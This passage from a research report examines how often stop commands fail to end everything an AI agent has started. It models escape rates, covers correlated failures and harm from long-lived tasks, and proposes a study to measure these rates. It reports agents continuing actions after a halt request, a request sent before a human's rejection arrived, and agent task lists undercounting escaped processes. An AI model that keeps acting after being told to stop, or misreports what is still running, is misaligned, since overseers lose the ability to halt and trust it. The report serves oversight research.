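That is less than 3% of the 155 tasks. For the same system, one researcher could report that 3% of tasks escape and another that 79% of stop commands leave something running.

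The alternative is one forced stop around the whole tree, such as killing a control group or deleting a virtual machine:

| Method | Probability that each step works | Chance that something escapes | Average number of tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed from parent to child | 0.99 | 79% | 4.3 |
| Passed from parent to child | 0.999 | 14% | 0.4 |
| One forced stop | 0.99 | 1% | 1.6 |
| One forced stop | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

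The forced stop fails far less often because only one step has to work. When it does fail, all 155 tasks keep running. That is easy to notice, but it also means the average number of tasks missed falls by much less than the chance of failure.

These figures assume that all 155 tasks are inside the boundary. If one had rented a server in another account, the forced stop would not reach that server, so the chance that something escapes would be 100% however reliable the stop was.

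*Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures in groups of agents, lists the agent framework CrewAI as having no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and on the number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, another framework, a user can cancel a group of agents, but agents that have already received a message continue.

### Failures that happen together

The calculation assumes that each link works or fails independently, but the experiments suggest that this is usually wrong. When Muku killed only the first process of each simulated agent, every child process survived, whether there was one agent or ten, so a link like this has a reliability of zero. When he used a tool that signals the whole process tree, no child survived.

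*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a similar fault in a test with 16 agents running scientific simulations. Signals reached the agents but not their simulation jobs, because the program that launched the jobs ran in its own session. This single cause affected every job, and the developers fixed it by signalling the whole process tree.

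Khan found an equally clear pattern in 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. When the framework paused for a person's approval, all 577 other actions due in the same step went ahead, while none of the 694 due later did. Khan tested a pause rather than a stop command, but the fault again depended on the workflow's structure, not on chance.

The 79% could be far too high if failures happen together. Suppose a fault breaks every link in 1% of runs and none in the rest. Each link still works 99% of the time, but the chance that any task escapes falls to 1%. In the runs where the fault occurs, all 155 tasks keep running.

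A fault may instead affect one type of task, such as programs that start their own session. Those programs then escape in every run, and repeating the stop command doesn't help. Some failures do seem random, though. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi found no cause.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what agents start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary child processes escape 0.1% of the time, detached programs half the time, and scheduled jobs every time:

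| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes | 990 | 900 |
| Detached programs | 9 | 90 |
| Scheduled jobs | 1 | 10 |
| Expected escapes per 1,000 tasks | 6.5 | 56 |

The two companies could use the same agent, with the same faults, and still have escape rates of 0.65% and 5.6%, so a single rate for "AI agents" would be of little use to either.

### How long escaped tasks last and what they can do

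Most commands that coding agents run are short, so most escaped tasks probably end on their own before anyone notices. The command that kept running after Ctrl-C in Joshi's test had at most 30 seconds left. But some tasks have no natural end, like the background scripts that an agent started in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

A few long-lived tasks can account for nearly all the running time. If 990 of 1,000 escaped tasks end within a minute and the other ten run for 30 days, the 990 run for at most 16.5 hours in total and the ten run for 7,200. The escape rate measured one second after the stop would be about 100 times as high as the rate measured an hour later, but the later rate would be a better guide to the electricity bill.

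A stray test program may do nothing worse than slow a laptop for a day, but other tasks can do lasting harm within a second. In one demonstration, Khan had an agent send a web request while a person was deciding whether to approve the work. The request arrived about half a second before the rejection. If it had been a payment, a later stop command could not have reversed it.

So a useful measurement has to record what each escaped task did, what it had permission to do, and how long it lasted. Munirathinam recorded part of this, counting 195 actions after the request to halt across the 120 trials in which stopping was left to the agent. Checking each action can also limit the harm from a task that is still running. Khan built a separate program that every sensitive action had to pass through, and in repeats of the 1,200 runs that program let none of these actions through before a person had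 decided.

### A study that would measure the rate

Researchers could measure the escape rate by planting stop commands in realistic work and checking the results from outside the agent. Recorded tasks like those that Biyani and colleagues used have no running processes to stop, so this study would need live runs:

1. Collect tasks that people really give to agents, with their permission, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.
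2. Give each run its own virtual machine and cloud account, so that anything new in either must come from that run.
3. Write down beforehand what the stop should cover. If the user asked for a nightly backup and wants to keep it, the backup has not escaped.
4. Take an inventory before the run and another just before the stop.
5. Send the stop at a random moment. Use the stop button in some runs, and in others a text request, killing the agent's program or blocking its model.
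6. Repeat the inventory after ten seconds, a minute, an hour, a day and 30 days.
7. Leave some runs alone, to show how long their tasks last without a stop.

The last step prevents a misleading success. If a command would have finished within ten seconds anyway, finding that it is no longer running after ten seconds does not show whether the stop worked.

Tests that stop an agent at random times may miss rare but risky moments. Joshi recommends stopping the agent before it sends a request to the model, while the reply is arriving, while a tool is running, while a person is deciding whether to approve an action, and while the agent is waiting to retry. Joshi also suggests repeating some of these tests 30 times to catch faults that depend on exact timing.

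The inventory must not rely on the agent's own records. If Li and colleagues had used Claude Code's task list, they would have counted no escapes in five runs instead of five. The researchers would need to check several places:

| What to look for | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Processes, including detached ones | the kernel's record of every process that starts or ends |
| Scheduled jobs | schedule tables and timers for every user |
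| Containers and background services | the programs that manage them |
| Rented machines and storage | the cloud provider's own list |
| Remaining access | keys, tokens and open connections |

Muku's tool checks the process list once a second, so it can miss a helper process that detaches itself before the first check. Muku suggests observing each process as it starts.

The later inventories must also look for new tasks, because a stop command can trigger new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that monitors a regular signal from an agent and starts a task when the signal ends. If that task was part of the work the command was meant to end, it should count as an escape even though it wasn't running when the researchers sent the command.

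For each type of task, the researchers could then report how many tasks had ended, how many were still running and how many had an unknown status at each check after the stop. They should also report the share of stop commands that left anything running, since the example with 155 tasks shows how much this can differ from the share of tasks left running. A company could estimate its own rate by weighting the results for each type by that type's share of its tasks.

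The study would have to be fairly large. If none of *n* independent runs has an escape, researchers can be 95% confident that the true share of runs with an escape is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 300 runs without an escape to show that the share is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Tasks in the same run don't count as independent, because one fault can affect them all. Twenty runs with 155 tasks each would produce 3,100 results, but these might provide little more evidence than 20 independent results.

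Developers update these agents often, so the researchers would have to record which version they tested and repeat the tests after major changes. They could log every request that left the virtual machine, but if an agent had passed work to another organisation, they would need that organisation's help to find out whether it was still acting on the request.
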